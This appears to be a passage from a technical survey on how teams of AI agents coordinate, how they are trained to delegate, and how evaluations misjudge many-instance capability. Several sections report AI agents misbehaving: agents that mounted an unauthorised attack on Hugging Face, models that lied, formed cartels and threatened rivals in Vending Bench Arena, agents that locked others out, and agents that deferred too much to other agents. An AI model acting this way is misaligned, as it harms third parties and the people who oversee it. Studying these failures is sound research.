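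*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) uses a milder correction. It multiplies $n$ by an efficiency $E$ below 1, partly because agents coordinate in natural language, which is ambiguous. With $E = 0.5$, 100 agents count as 50, and the speed-up falls only from 9.2 to 8.5. If $E$ stays the same as the team grows, an extra agent never slows the job down. But if agents in larger teams spend more of their time on coordination, $E$ falls, and adding agents beyond some team size can again slow the job down.

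*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* tested Amdahl's law on teams of up to five agents with 20 small programming jobs. In one version 18 of the jobs were independent, in another ten formed a chain, and in a third 16 depended on each other. For five agents, the law allows maximum speed-ups of about 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 respectively. When the researchers assigned the jobs in advance, the speed-ups on the three versions followed the predicted order. The typical speed-up on the most parallel version was about 2.2 across team sizes, significantly below the limit, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that came close to it. On the most sequential version, teams finished 1.13 times as fast as a single agent but used 5.8 times as many tokens.

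When the agents had to choose their own jobs, the median speed-up across all versions was 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent. Agents overwrote each other's files and started jobs before the earlier jobs they relied on were finished. Assigning jobs in advance raised the median to 1.36, but agents then waited longer for their slowest teammate. The term $p/n$ leaves out this wait because it assumes that all agents finish at the same time.

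### Which steps can be divided

Amdahl's law takes $p$ as given. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) shows how far agents can divide three kinds of task. Its agents are idealised transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each agent holds an equal share of the input and sends messages one token long. The paper measures time by the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another.

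One task is to decide whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. A single agent has to work through the whole string, so 1,024 digits take about 1,024 steps. If 32 agents each check 32 digits and then combine their results in pairs over five rounds, the chain is only about 37 steps long. With $N$ digits and $w$ agents, its length is roughly

$$\frac{N}{w} + \log_2 w$$

Saving time requires more messages as the team grows, and extra attempts can't replace those messages. If the agents each read the whole string and voted without talking, the number of agents needed to finish in a similarly short time would grow faster than any power of the string's length.

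Another task is to answer questions such as "Who is the boss of the friend of George?" when different agents hold different facts. One agent has to find George's friend before any agent can look up that friend's boss. A question with $k$ links takes about $k$ sequential steps in the worst case, however many agents there are. The battery project would have the same problem if the client wanted to know who makes the cells in Germany's best-selling battery, and then who supplies that company's lithium.

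The third task, looking up a single fact, needs almost no communication. More agents can search a longer document, but they save no time, because one idealised transformer can already find the fact in one step.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also prove that a team can't reduce total work by more than a constant factor, since one agent could imitate each member in turn. Teams of real agents did use fewer tokens on the puzzle games in the previous section, so a real single agent evidently doesn't search the way a good team does. The proofs concern exact problems and worst cases, and the imitating agent needs a context window that can hold everything the team has read.

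### Channels and summaries

If any two agents in a team of $n$ peers may need to talk, the number of possible channels is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

If every pair of agents has a channel, five agents have 10 channels, ten have 45 and a hundred have 4,950. Doubling the team roughly quadruples the total number of message tokens its agents read, but only doubles the reading time, because agents can read simultaneously.

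Under a fixed token budget, this reading leaves fewer tokens for thinking. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) analyses the trade-off for debates. Suppose a team splits 100,000 tokens equally, and each agent reads one 500-token message from every other agent. Five agents have 20,000 tokens each and use 2,000 for reading. Ten agents have 10,000 each and use 4,500. Fifteen agents have about 6,700 each, which is less than the 7,000 they would need for reading.

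In a hierarchy, a lead with 99 workers needs 99 channels, compared with 4,950 if every pair of agents communicates directly. But if each worker returns a 2,000-token summary, the lead has to read 198,000 tokens. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues point out that this layout only moves the context problem to the lead, and suggest combining summaries in stages. With nine sub-leads, each in charge of ten workers, the lead reads 18,000 tokens. But each worker's findings then pass through two summaries, and if each summary keeps a given detail 80% of the time, the detail reaches the lead 64% of the time.

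Better summaries would keep more of the important details, but sometimes nobody can tell in advance which details are important. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an extreme case. Three agents each hold a random digit, 0 or 1, and must work out whether the sum is odd. Any two digits leave odd and even equally likely, so each digit looks worthless until all three are together. If a sub-lead drops one to save space, nobody can work out the answer from the other two.

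### Adding agents to a late project

Fred Brooks, who had managed work on IBM's operating system OS/360, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Brooks called this an "outrageous oversimplification", but his reasons are sound. Newcomers have to learn the project, the people who know it have to stop their own work to teach them, and a larger team has more communication channels to maintain.

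Suppose five programmers have ten days of work left, or 50 programmer-days. Their manager adds five more, who need ten days to learn the project and take up half of the original programmers' time. After ten days the team has done only 25 programmer-days of work. All ten programmers then need another two and a half days to do the rest, so the project finishes two and a half days late. This estimate leaves out any added communication between programmers, though the number of pairs who might need to talk rises from 10 to 45.

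Agents can avoid most of the teaching. A scaffold can start a new instance with a copy of an existing agent's context, so that the newcomer has everything the original has read and no agent has to stop work. If five agents became ten this way, and the remaining work divided cleanly, they would finish in five days. But each copy inherits any mistakes in the original's context and has only as much free space as the original had left. If the original has used 150,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window, each copy has 50,000 left.

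Developers often start agents without such a copy, and those agents then need the learning period Brooks described. Carlini ran nearly 2,000 sessions to build the C compiler. Each started in a fresh environment with no context, and the agents spent significant time orienting themselves. He told them to keep extensive notes on the project's progress, which shortens the learning period but doesn't eliminate it.

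Copying an agent also doesn't reduce the number of communication channels a team needs. Two copies know the same things only until they start on different work, and someone still has to divide the remaining work into more parts. Brooks's argument therefore applies to agents mainly where the parts of a project depend on each other, and much less where new staff would slow the project mainly because they need training.

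The evidence for a best team size is weak. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 Kimi K2 agents build eight web applications. The number of tokens used per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose. A low figure may only mean that each agent did less, since tokens were counted per agent rather than per finished application. Total token use rose throughout, and beyond eight agents it rose faster than the team grew, as one would expect if communication was taking up more of the work.

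Wu and colleagues also tried a version of Brooks's remedy, the "surgical team", in which a coordinator directs specialists who have little direct contact with each other. It produced work of competitive quality and used a similar number of tokens to existing frameworks, but took longer.

### What an ideal reader could do

The limits so far mostly concern time and tokens. Jacob Marschak's 1955 theory of teams leads to a limit on the quality of the result. In this theory, team members share a goal but have different information. Sun and colleagues use the theory to explain why their collaboration tax is usually positive.

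Let $x$ be all the facts of a task, divided between two agents. However the agents talk, their answer depends only on $x$ and on chance. An ideal decision-maker that has all of $x$ can therefore do at least as well, because it could always imitate them. It could write both sides of the conversation and give the answer the pair would have given. If $U$ is the score, $\pi_{\text{team}}$ the way the team's answer depends on the facts, and $\pi^*$ the best possible way of answering from them, then

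$$\mathbb{E}\,[U(x, \pi^*(x))] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\,[U(x, \pi_{\text{team}}(x))]$$

In the calendar example, one reader with both calendars could imitate the whole exchange between London and Paris, or just look for the free hour. Sun and colleagues prove the result for two agents, but the imitation argument works for any number. The team can match the ideal reader only if its messages carry everything that matters to the answer, and a limit on the length of the conversation may prevent that.

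A team of agents can do much worse than one agent given the same facts. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took questions about legal, financial, medical and software documents and isolated a minimal set of facts that together settle each answer. Across eight models, the success rate was on average 22.9 percentage points lower when these facts were divided among several agents than when one agent had them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find their facts in the source documents. This second drop doesn't show that teamwork lowers success, because the comparison didn't include a single agent that had to read all the documents.

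A team could well beat that single model on long documents. If the sales reports in the battery project run to five million tokens and the context window holds one million, no agent can hold all of $x$ at once. A single agent has to read in stages, summarising each part before discarding it, and each summary is a handoff to its later self. The team and the single agent then both lose information, and the theorem doesn't show which loses more.

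A single agent may also fail to use everything that fits in its context. Tran and Kiela call the part it can use the effective context, $\tilde{C}$. A team's messages can contain more information about the answer than $\tilde{C}$ does, though never more than the full context $C$. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found an example when they had Llama 3.3, a 2024 model, look for a sentence hidden in a long text. As the text grew, a vote among agents that each read all of it became less accurate, while a chain of agents that each read a short piece stayed accurate. Models that use long texts more reliably have less to gain from dividing them this way.

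The proof also does not rule out the few cases in which Sun and colleagues' pairs beat a single agent on short puzzles, because it compares the team with the best possible way of answering, which an actual model may not achieve.

The inequality also applies only to a fixed set of facts, $x$. Agents that search the web or run experiments can find facts that weren't in $x$, and ten agents can search more places before a deadline than one. But if a competitor has never published its sales figures, neither a team nor an ideal reader can recover them from the documents.

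### Speed, quality and redesign

| Limit | What it bounds | What can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that need earlier results | Speed | Splitting the steps differently |
| Channels between peers | Speed and cost | A hierarchy, or parts that need less contact |
| Summaries in a hierarchy | Quality | Access to the original material |
| Divided information | Quality, compared with an ideal reader | One context that holds all the facts |
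| Facts that nobody has | Quality | New searches or experiments |

When a team has a deadline, a limit on its speed also limits the quality of its work, because the team has to hand in whatever it has finished. If the client can wait, the limit delays the result without making it worse.

A team's speed is not enough to determine how much of a task is sequential. Cursor's twenty agents with a shared lock worked about as fast as two or three. By Amdahl's law, that would mean 30% to 47% of the job could not be divided among agents. But most of the waiting came from the lock, which the developers removed without changing the browser they wanted to build.

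Carlini's compiler project hit a limit that came from the task as he had set it, because compiling the Linux kernel was a single test. He split that test into parts by using GCC to compile most of the files, though the goal was still a compiler that could build the whole kernel. This required a finished compiler to compare against, which a team building something new wouldn't have.

A larger job can also increase the speed-up from using many agents. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson objected that people with more processors tend to solve bigger problems rather than solve the same problem faster. If the client wanted a report on 200 markets instead of the original two, there would be 900 hours of reading. A hundred agents could do the reading in nine hours, and an hour of planning and combining would bring the total to ten. One agent would need 901 hours, so the speed-up would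 be about 90 instead of 9. This works if the client wants a separate report on each market. If the client wants one recommendation based on all 200, combining the findings will take much longer than an hour, so the sequential part grows with the job.

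## How coordination changes with better models, training and design

Better agents can't remove limits that come from the task itself. Most other failures come from how current agents behave, and researchers disagree about how long these will last. Some expect newer models, better prompts and training to fix them. Others expect them to persist, because more capable agents aren't necessarily more cooperative. A few think they will matter less over time, because a strong single agent often doesn't need a team.

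### Failures that have already shrunk

One argument that coordination failures reflect an engineering gap is that some losses have fallen a lot. In Sun and colleagues' puzzles, the weakest models scored about half as much in pairs as they did alone, while GPT-5 scored only about 6% lower, and a better prompt recovered part of the average loss. Newer Claude models merge far more of their code than older ones, and Cursor's agents stopped queuing for a shared lock once the developers redesigned the system. The tasks hardly changed in these cases, so they can't have been the main obstacle.

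Schmid (2026), in *How Agents Manage Other Agents*, argues that better models have made some product designs practical that used to be too fragile, such as a lead agent that manages a pool of long-running workers, or agents that message each other directly. This is a developer's judgement, and the measurements are less encouraging. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.8 agents recovered only a small part of their losses on shared code by exchanging messages.

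### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that training would replace hand-written team designs. At the time, Anthropic's research system relied on long prompts that fixed the workers' roles and told the lead agent how many workers to start. Epoch AI compared such prompts to "let's think step by step", a phrase people added to get better reasoning from a model until developers trained models to reason without it. Epoch AI also argued that an agent that has seen the task can choose the number of workers better than a developer writing the prompt in advance.

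According to the forecast, companies would pay for this training because parallel work improves results and saves time. It also saves memory, because an agent that does five separate jobs in a row still holds the text of the first four when it reaches the fifth, while five agents each hold only the text of their own job.

Epoch AI acknowledged that agent teams cost more, that they help mainly with tasks whose parts need little shared context, and that future models might do parallel work internally. It thought major announcements could come within a year or two, and the first came five months later from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

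### Why it is hard to reward a team

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. A team usually gets one score for its whole result, so developers face the credit assignment problem of deciding how much credit to give each agent, message or decision.

The simplest solution gives every agent the team's score, but then each agent's own contribution gets lost among the others. Suppose the score is the sum of $n$ independent contributions that all vary equally. The correlation between one agent's contribution and the team's score is then

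$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This is 0.32 for ten agents and 0.10 for a hundred. The number of runs needed to tell whether an agent is doing well grows roughly in proportion to team size, and each run also costs more. An agent that does nothing still gets rewarded when the others succeed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of this research, also describes the reverse problem, in which a single message that exposes a fatal flaw in the plan can rescue a run of 1,500 steps but earns no more credit than a routine step.

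Developers could instead credit each agent with how much the score would have dropped without it. This fails when agents' contributions overlap or depend on each other. If two workers both discover that a competitor is cutting prices, the fact stays in the report when either worker is removed, so neither gets any credit. If a forecast needs one fact from each worker, removing either ruins it, so both get full credit.

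The Shapley value, from game theory, handles both cases by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have been assembled. If $N$ is the full team of $n$ agents and $R(S)$ is the score of a smaller team $S$, agent $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[R(S \cup \{i\}) - R(S)\bigr]$$

Each worker in the two examples gets half the credit. But ten agents can form 1,024 different teams, counting the empty one, and 20 agents can form over a million. An exact calculation would need a score for each team. Zhang describes SHARP, a method that uses Shapley credit, but only for teams with fixed membership. When a lead decides how many workers to start, the membership is itself a decision to evaluate during training.

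Ordinary records can be badly misleading about whether a lead agent was right to start workers. Suppose workers raise the success rate on hard tasks from 20% to 40% but make no difference on easy tasks, where the lead succeeds 90% of the time on its own. A lead that chooses well starts workers only for hard tasks. Its records then show 40% success with workers and 90% without, which makes the workers look harmful. To measure their real effect, developers have to run the same task from the same point both with and without workers.

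More frequent rewards, such as points for useful messages or successful tool calls, reduce the need to divide up a final score. But agents may exploit them by writing longer messages or calling tools for no reason, and a judge built from the same family of models may come to share the agents' faults. Some skills have also had little attention, such as deciding when to stop. Zhang found no reinforcement learning method for this among the 84 papers and other works in the survey, although failing to recognise when to stop made up 12% of the labels in the Berkeley study.

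### How Moonshot trained a swarm

Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K2.5 on January 27, 2026, according to its *Agent Swarm*. In swarm mode, a lead agent can start up to 100 workers, which can make a combined total of up to 1,500 tool calls. The lead defines the workers' roles as it goes.

The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains that training changed only the lead agent. The workers were frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and the lead treated their replies as tool output. Moonshot therefore didn't have to divide credit among the workers, which is hard because whether the final answer is right doesn't show how well each worker did. The drawback is that the workers never learn from the team's results to write better summaries or ask better questions.

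The lead's reward had three parts:

$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}$$

The first part, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures the final result. The second, $r_{\text{parallel}}$, rewards starting workers, because a lead in training can settle into doing everything itself without learning whether workers would help. A lead could collect this reward by starting workers with nothing useful to do, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ gives a reward when workers complete their assigned jobs. Moonshot gradually reduced the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so that by the end of training only the final result was rewarded.

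Moonshot also limited runs by "critical steps", which count only the slowest worker at each stage. If $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the lead takes in stage $t$ and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ the number worker $i$ takes, then

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_t \Bigl( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \Bigr)$$

Suppose the lead takes one step to start three workers, which need 10, 20 and 60 steps. The team takes 91 steps in total but only 61 critical steps, which are the lead's one step and the longest worker's 60. Splitting the longest job into two jobs of 30 steps reduces the critical steps to 31. Adding ten more workers with 20 steps each leaves the count at 31, so a limit on critical steps rewards speed but does not penalise extra workers.

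The training tasks included searches across many sources, long documents and large batches of downloads, all hard for one agent to finish within its limits. The prompts never told the lead to use workers.

### What the swarm achieved

| Test | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find on the web) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many items from many sources) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
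| Moonshot's own test of very large jobs | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given quality 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its advantage grew as the required quality rose.

A single agent achieved most of the swarm's gain on BrowseComp with a simple change. It discarded its accumulated history when its context overflowed and scored 74.9, which accounts for about 14 of the 18 points the swarm gained. The remaining 3.5 points may come from extra compute, since the main limit was on critical steps. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, gives the limits on this test as 15 steps for the lead agent and 100 for each worker.

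These scores also don't measure how much the training helped. That would require a comparison with the same swarm under an untrained lead. Accuracy and the use of parallel workers rose together during training, which could be because the lead was learning to delegate well or because it was getting better at the tasks themselves.

*SwarmBench* (2026) partly tests this by using different models as leads. It measures the average number of workers running at once and the time saved compared with running the same work in sequence. Kimi K2.5 ran the most workers at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The time saved depended on whether the lead avoided needless waiting and repeated work. Moonshot's training seems to have overcome Kimi's tendency to delegate too little, but it's less clear that it made Kimi delegate better than other strong models do.

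The next version, released in April, raised the limits to 300 workers and 4,000 steps, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*. The company still reports a speed-up of about 4.5 times. If that figure holds for the larger swarm, the number of available workers probably did not limit its speed.

Epoch AI correctly predicted that a company would soon train agents to delegate without fixed roles, as Moonshot has done. But Moonshot's worker agents report only to the lead agent, so its results provide little evidence on whether training can teach peers to cooperate on shared work.

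### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

As of May 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed whether it trained its coding agents to coordinate, according to Zhang. OpenAI has since said more, after a group of its agents coordinated an unauthorised attack on the company Hugging Face during security tests. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that OpenAI had trained agents to work as subagents under an orchestrator. OpenAI believes this training played an important role in making them defer to other agents. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably does similar training, but this is unconfirmed.

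A worker that follows its lead's instructions is useful in a well-run team, but a weakness when the instructions are wrong or come from an agent that has no authority to give them. GPT-5 did very badly in the fault-injection experiments when its prompt told it to trust another agent unconditionally. Training that makes a hierarchy work more smoothly could therefore also help errors and bad behaviour spread.

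Anderson expects that rewarding each agent for its own contribution might lead agents to exaggerate what they did, leave hard work to others, or obscure their methods so that teammates can't adopt them. If this prediction is right, it would be a serious problem for peer teams, whose advantage comes from sharing discoveries early.

Better evidence comes from Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. When it left this training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. How agents treat each other therefore depends at least partly on developers' training choices, and can change from one model to the next.

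### More capable but not more cooperative

The case that coordination will remain a problem rests largely on Anthropic's experiments. In the game-building groups, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by not sharing files, and the exception, Sonnet 5, comes from a smaller line of models. When agents had incompatible instructions, Mythos models usually reached a truce, but they often locked the other agents out first, and a more capable agent can use such tactics sooner and more effectively.

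There are also reasons to doubt that agents will pick up human ways of cooperating. People depend on norms and reputations that discourage bad behaviour. Agents have read about these, but a new instance has no reputation to lose, and its developer can copy or reassign it at any time. People often hold long meetings before they start work. Anthropic points out that explaining a situation takes an agent about as much work as acting on it, so discussing a change before making it may make less sense for agents.

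But some kinds of coordination improve with ability. More capable models were better at using facts that only one agent knew, and newer ones were better at spotting an unreliable source. Handling information seems to follow general ability fairly closely, while sharing work and settling conflicts follow it much less. If a smaller model like Sonnet 5 can cooperate better than a larger one, something other than size made the difference, and developers may be able to find it and train for it. All these models come from one company, which makes it hard to separate the effects of ability from those of training.

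Anthropic concluded in August 2026 that nothing in its results suggests the failures are permanent, "but nothing suggests they will fix themselves, either." The first claim is well supported. The second is a little too strong for lost information, which has become less of a problem with each generation of models, though companies may have trained models to lose less information without saying so. Anthropic also called for training environments that put agents under social pressures like those that shaped people, and for shared systems designed for users that can copy and improve themselves.

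### Doing without a team

*Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, by the developers of the coding agent OpenHands, argues that there is much less need for specialised agents now that one model can do most of what separate specialists did. If the model lacks a skill, developers can train it further. A single agent can also have all the tools, and the few general ones that OpenHands uses, for writing code, running code and browsing the web, cover most of what teams of specialists do. Using one agent also avoids misunderstandings between agents.

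A design can also become unnecessary as models improve. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that scaffolds contain assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these become outdated. A separate planning agent that helped a 2024 model may only add a handoff for a 2026 model. Willison (2026) advises against dividing work among dozens of specialists, because subagents are mainly useful for keeping bulky material out of the main agent's context. The main agent can debug and review its own work if it has enough tokens left. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* likewise recommends them for side tasks that don't need the full context, such as finding out whether a project already has a function for formatting dates.

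Moonshot's later models support this view. The Decoder reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 83.2 on BrowseComp, apparently as a single agent, well above the K2.5 swarm's 78.4 less than three months earlier. Claw Times, a less reliable source, gives 86.3 for K2.6 in swarm mode. If both figures are right, the K2.6 swarm beat a single agent by only about three points. The newer Kimi K3 has reached 91.2, which leaves little room for a team to raise the score on this test.

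BrowseComp questions have short answers, though, and some jobs are much too large for one context window. The five million tokens of sales reports in the earlier example would fill Kimi K2.5's 256,000-token window about 20 times. Kimi K3 has a window of a million tokens, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, so the reports would fill it five times. A larger window reduces the number of handoffs but doesn't eliminate them.

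Those handoffs don't require a team, since a single agent can also read in stages. So the size of a job is a weaker reason to use many agents than it first appears. OpenHands co-founder Robert Brennan still recommends parallel agents for very large reorganisations of code. In AI Engineer's *Automating Large-Scale Refactors with Parallel Agents*, he advises giving each agent a limited task and its own workspace, stating which tasks depend on others, and checking the work before mistakes accumulate.

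Urgency is a much better reason to use a team. By Amdahl's law, ten agents could finish the earlier ten-hour report in about two hours, while a single agent would miss any deadline shorter than ten hours. The case for a single agent is weakest for urgent work that can be split into independent parts, and strongest against teams of specialists, particularly once one agent succeeds on about half of the tasks alone.

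### Changing only the layout

Since models, tools and team designs usually change together, it is hard to tell how much the design matters. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (May 2026), Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared five teams of Claude Opus 4.6 agents that had the same model and information and differed only in layout. The teams forecast 100 events from the betting site Polymarket, all settled after the model's training data ended. Agents could see the market's price history but couldn't search the web.

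The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better.

| Layout | Brier score | Tokens per event |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher, then analyst, then forecaster | 0.153 | 55,253 |
| Average of three independent agents | 0.159 | 15,362 |
| Lead with three specialists | 0.162 | 49,215 |
| Debate over two rounds | 0.170 | 36,015 |
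| Discussion until the agents agree | 0.181 | 15,113 |
| Market price alone | 0.152 | none |

No difference between any two layouts was statistically significant, even before correcting for the ten comparisons. The ranking is also fragile. In one event, the price of oil reached a certain level, which the team that worked in sequence had given an 85% chance and the debating team 12%. This event alone accounts for more than 40% of the gap between their scores. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that about 500 events would be enough to confirm that discussion until agreement is worse than the other layouts.

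They also split each score into three parts:

$$B = \text{UNC} + \text{REL} - \text{RES}$$

UNC is the uncertainty of the questions themselves and is the same for every team. REL measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happen, and RES measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. The team that had to agree did worst on both, with a REL of 0.026 and a RES of 0.094. In one case, its agents started with different estimates of an actress's chance of an award nomination and converged on a poor compromise of 35%. The other four teams said 83% to 87%, and she was nominated.

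The study doesn't show whether a team was worth using, because it had no single agent for comparison and the teams used very different numbers of tokens. An agent that repeated the market price would have scored slightly better than the best team, so the study was a poor test of what good coordination can add. The most useful result for developers is that averaging three independent forecasts was almost as accurate as the best layout and used less than a third of the tokens.

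### Which failures seem likely to last

In this table, "trend" means how a failure has changed with newer models or with training, as far as the experiments show.

| Failure | Main cause | Trend | Known remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts lost in briefs and summaries | The writer can't foresee what the reader will need | Shrinking | Fuller briefs, questions, access to the original material |
| Private facts that go unused | Facts that everyone knows dominate the discussion | Shrinking, but still severe in all but the best model tested | One agent with all the facts, if they fit |
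| Duplicated work | Vague briefs, or similar agents that make the same choice | Not measured | Clear limits for each task, and a way to claim it |
| Clashing changes to shared code | Agents learn of each other's decisions too late | Fewer clashes, partly because agents share less | Taking turns, separate parts, tests of the combined program |
| Queues and deadlocks | Similar agents act at the same moment | Differs between models | Simple rules or a schedule |
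| Fights over incompatible goals | Conflicting instructions | More truces, sometimes after a lockout | A person who sets priorities |
| Approval of flawed work | The checker lacks the original request or tests only what is easy | Unclear | Outside tests, and a checker that knows the request |
| Shared mistakes | Agents run on the same model | No clear improvement | Different models, outside tests |
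| Agreement on a wrong answer | Pressure to agree | Unclear | Separate answers before any discussion |
| Too few workers, or useless ones | The lead hasn't learned when to delegate | Improving with training | Rewards for the result and for time saved |
| Too much deference to other agents | Probably training to follow a lead | May grow as companies train more subagents | None established |
| Waiting for earlier results | The structure of the task | Permanent for a given way of doing the task | Dividing the task differently |

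## How coordination failures bias measurements of many instances

Evaluators who want to know what many instances of a model could do together have to test a particular team. If 20 agents fail to break into a test network because they keep overwriting each other's files, the score applies only to that team, and a better-organised team of the same agents might get in. Many evaluators avoid this problem by testing single agents and estimating from their scores what a group could do. These estimates leave out coordination failures, so they can be much too high, but they also leave out anything agents gain by communicating.

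### Why measurements come out too low

In the notation of the first section, aggregate capability $C(n, B, S, T)$ depends on the scaffold $S$. Someone assessing risk usually wants to know the best result that any scaffold could produce with the same number of agents $n$, budget $B$ and task $T$:

$$C^*(n, B, T) = \max_S \, C(n, B, S, T)$$

Apart from random variation, a test of one scaffold can only show that $C^*$ is at least as high as the score, and $C^*$ can be much higher. On one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, arranging 100 agents in teams of ten nearly tripled the best score. An evaluator who tried only separate agents would have missed this gain.

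Small token budgets also make agents look less capable than they are. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents increasingly large token budgets. Agents solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only once the budget reached 10 million tokens, and some of these took up to 50 million. AISI also estimated time horizons, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, the time horizon on cyber tasks rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

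A low token budget can make AI progress look slower than it is, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models from the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. With a difference of that size, a time horizon that appeared to double every 4.7 months at the smaller budget would double every 2.9 months at the larger one.

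The number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time $h$ a person would need, roughly as $h^{0.7}$ to $h^{1.0}$, so a task that takes a person ten times as long takes an agent five to ten times as many tokens. With a fixed budget, agents run out of tokens on the longest tasks first, and these are often the tasks people would most want a team for.

Choosing a token budget is harder for teams, because evaluators can limit each agent's tokens or the whole team's. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model managed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Ten agents that split 30 million tokens evenly have 3 million each. If they fail, this may be because no agent got far enough to discover anything worth sharing, as happened to Park and colleagues' teams when five agents had to split one agent's budget of moves.

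A model may also do badly in a team because its developer never trained it for teamwork. The developer may later train the same base model to delegate, which can make the earlier result out of date. If the model's weights are public, other people can train it too.

### Why measurements come out too high

The simplest way to overestimate a team's output is to multiply one agent's output by the number of copies. For the ten-hour battery report, this method predicts that 100 agents will finish in six minutes. They need at least 65 minutes by Amdahl's law, because the hour of planning and combining can't be divided among them.

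Human help can inflate a result too, and is harder to notice. Carlini's agents all kept fixing the same compiler bug until he worked out how to split the problem, so the project shows what 16 agents can do when a skilled engineer is watching for bottlenecks. Some studies include such help on purpose. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, people had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. With Claude Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is a sensible way to compare two models as tools, but a person directed each run, so the result doesn't show what a hundred copies of a model could do without a hundred people to direct them.

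Best@k assumes a perfect judge that picks a successful attempt whenever there is one. On a benchmark the official scoring can do this, but people working on a new problem usually have only an imperfect test. Suppose a test passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the user picks at random from the answers that pass. If agents are right a quarter of the time, then out of 100 attempts about 25 right answers and 4 wrong ones pass, and the user picks a right one 87% of the time. If agents are right only 1% of the time, about one right answer and five wrong ones pass, and the user picks a right one about 17% of the time. On a task that no agent can do, the user almost certainly gets a wrong answer that passed the test. An imperfect test does the most damage on hard tasks, where people would most want to make extra attempts.

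Finally, the test tasks may be easier to divide than the work they are meant to represent. A team that does well at looking up 1,000 separate facts may do badly at designing a product whose parts have to fit together. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* avoids this by excluding work that people could trivially split. It treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so easily divided work doesn't inflate the time horizon. But this also excludes the kind of work that many instances do best, so a short time horizon is not evidence that many copies would achieve little.

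### A hundred attempts at a 5% success rate

Suppose evaluators run a model once on each of many tasks, and it succeeds on 5% of them. They want to know how many tasks it would solve with 100 independent attempts at each. If every attempt has a 5% chance, at least one succeeds almost always:

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

This assumes that all the tasks are equally hard for the model. Suppose instead that it solves a fifth of the tasks on a quarter of its attempts and never solves the rest. Its average is still 5%, but 100 attempts at each task now solve only 20% of the tasks. If the user must then pick one attempt for each task, and picks a correct one half the time when one exists, only 10% of the tasks end with a right answer.

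| Independent attempts | Prediction from the 5% average | Only a fifth of tasks solvable, perfect judge | Only a fifth of tasks solvable, judge right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% (no choice needed) |
| 5 | 23% | 15% | 8% |
| 20 | 64% | 20% | 10% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 20% | 10% |

A judge that is right on half of the solvable tasks does twice as well as random choice. Choosing at random among the 100 attempts would be right on a quarter of the solvable tasks, and therefore on 5% of all tasks, the same as making a single attempt.

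Predictions from an average err in this direction whenever tasks differ in difficulty. If $p$ is the model's success rate on a given task, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[1 - (1-p)^k\bigr] \;\le\; 1 - \bigl(1 - \mathbb{E}[p]\bigr)^k$$

The left side is the true share of tasks that $k$ attempts solve, and the right side is the share predicted from the average. Extra attempts help less as $p$ rises, so more of them are mostly wasted on tasks the model already does reliably.

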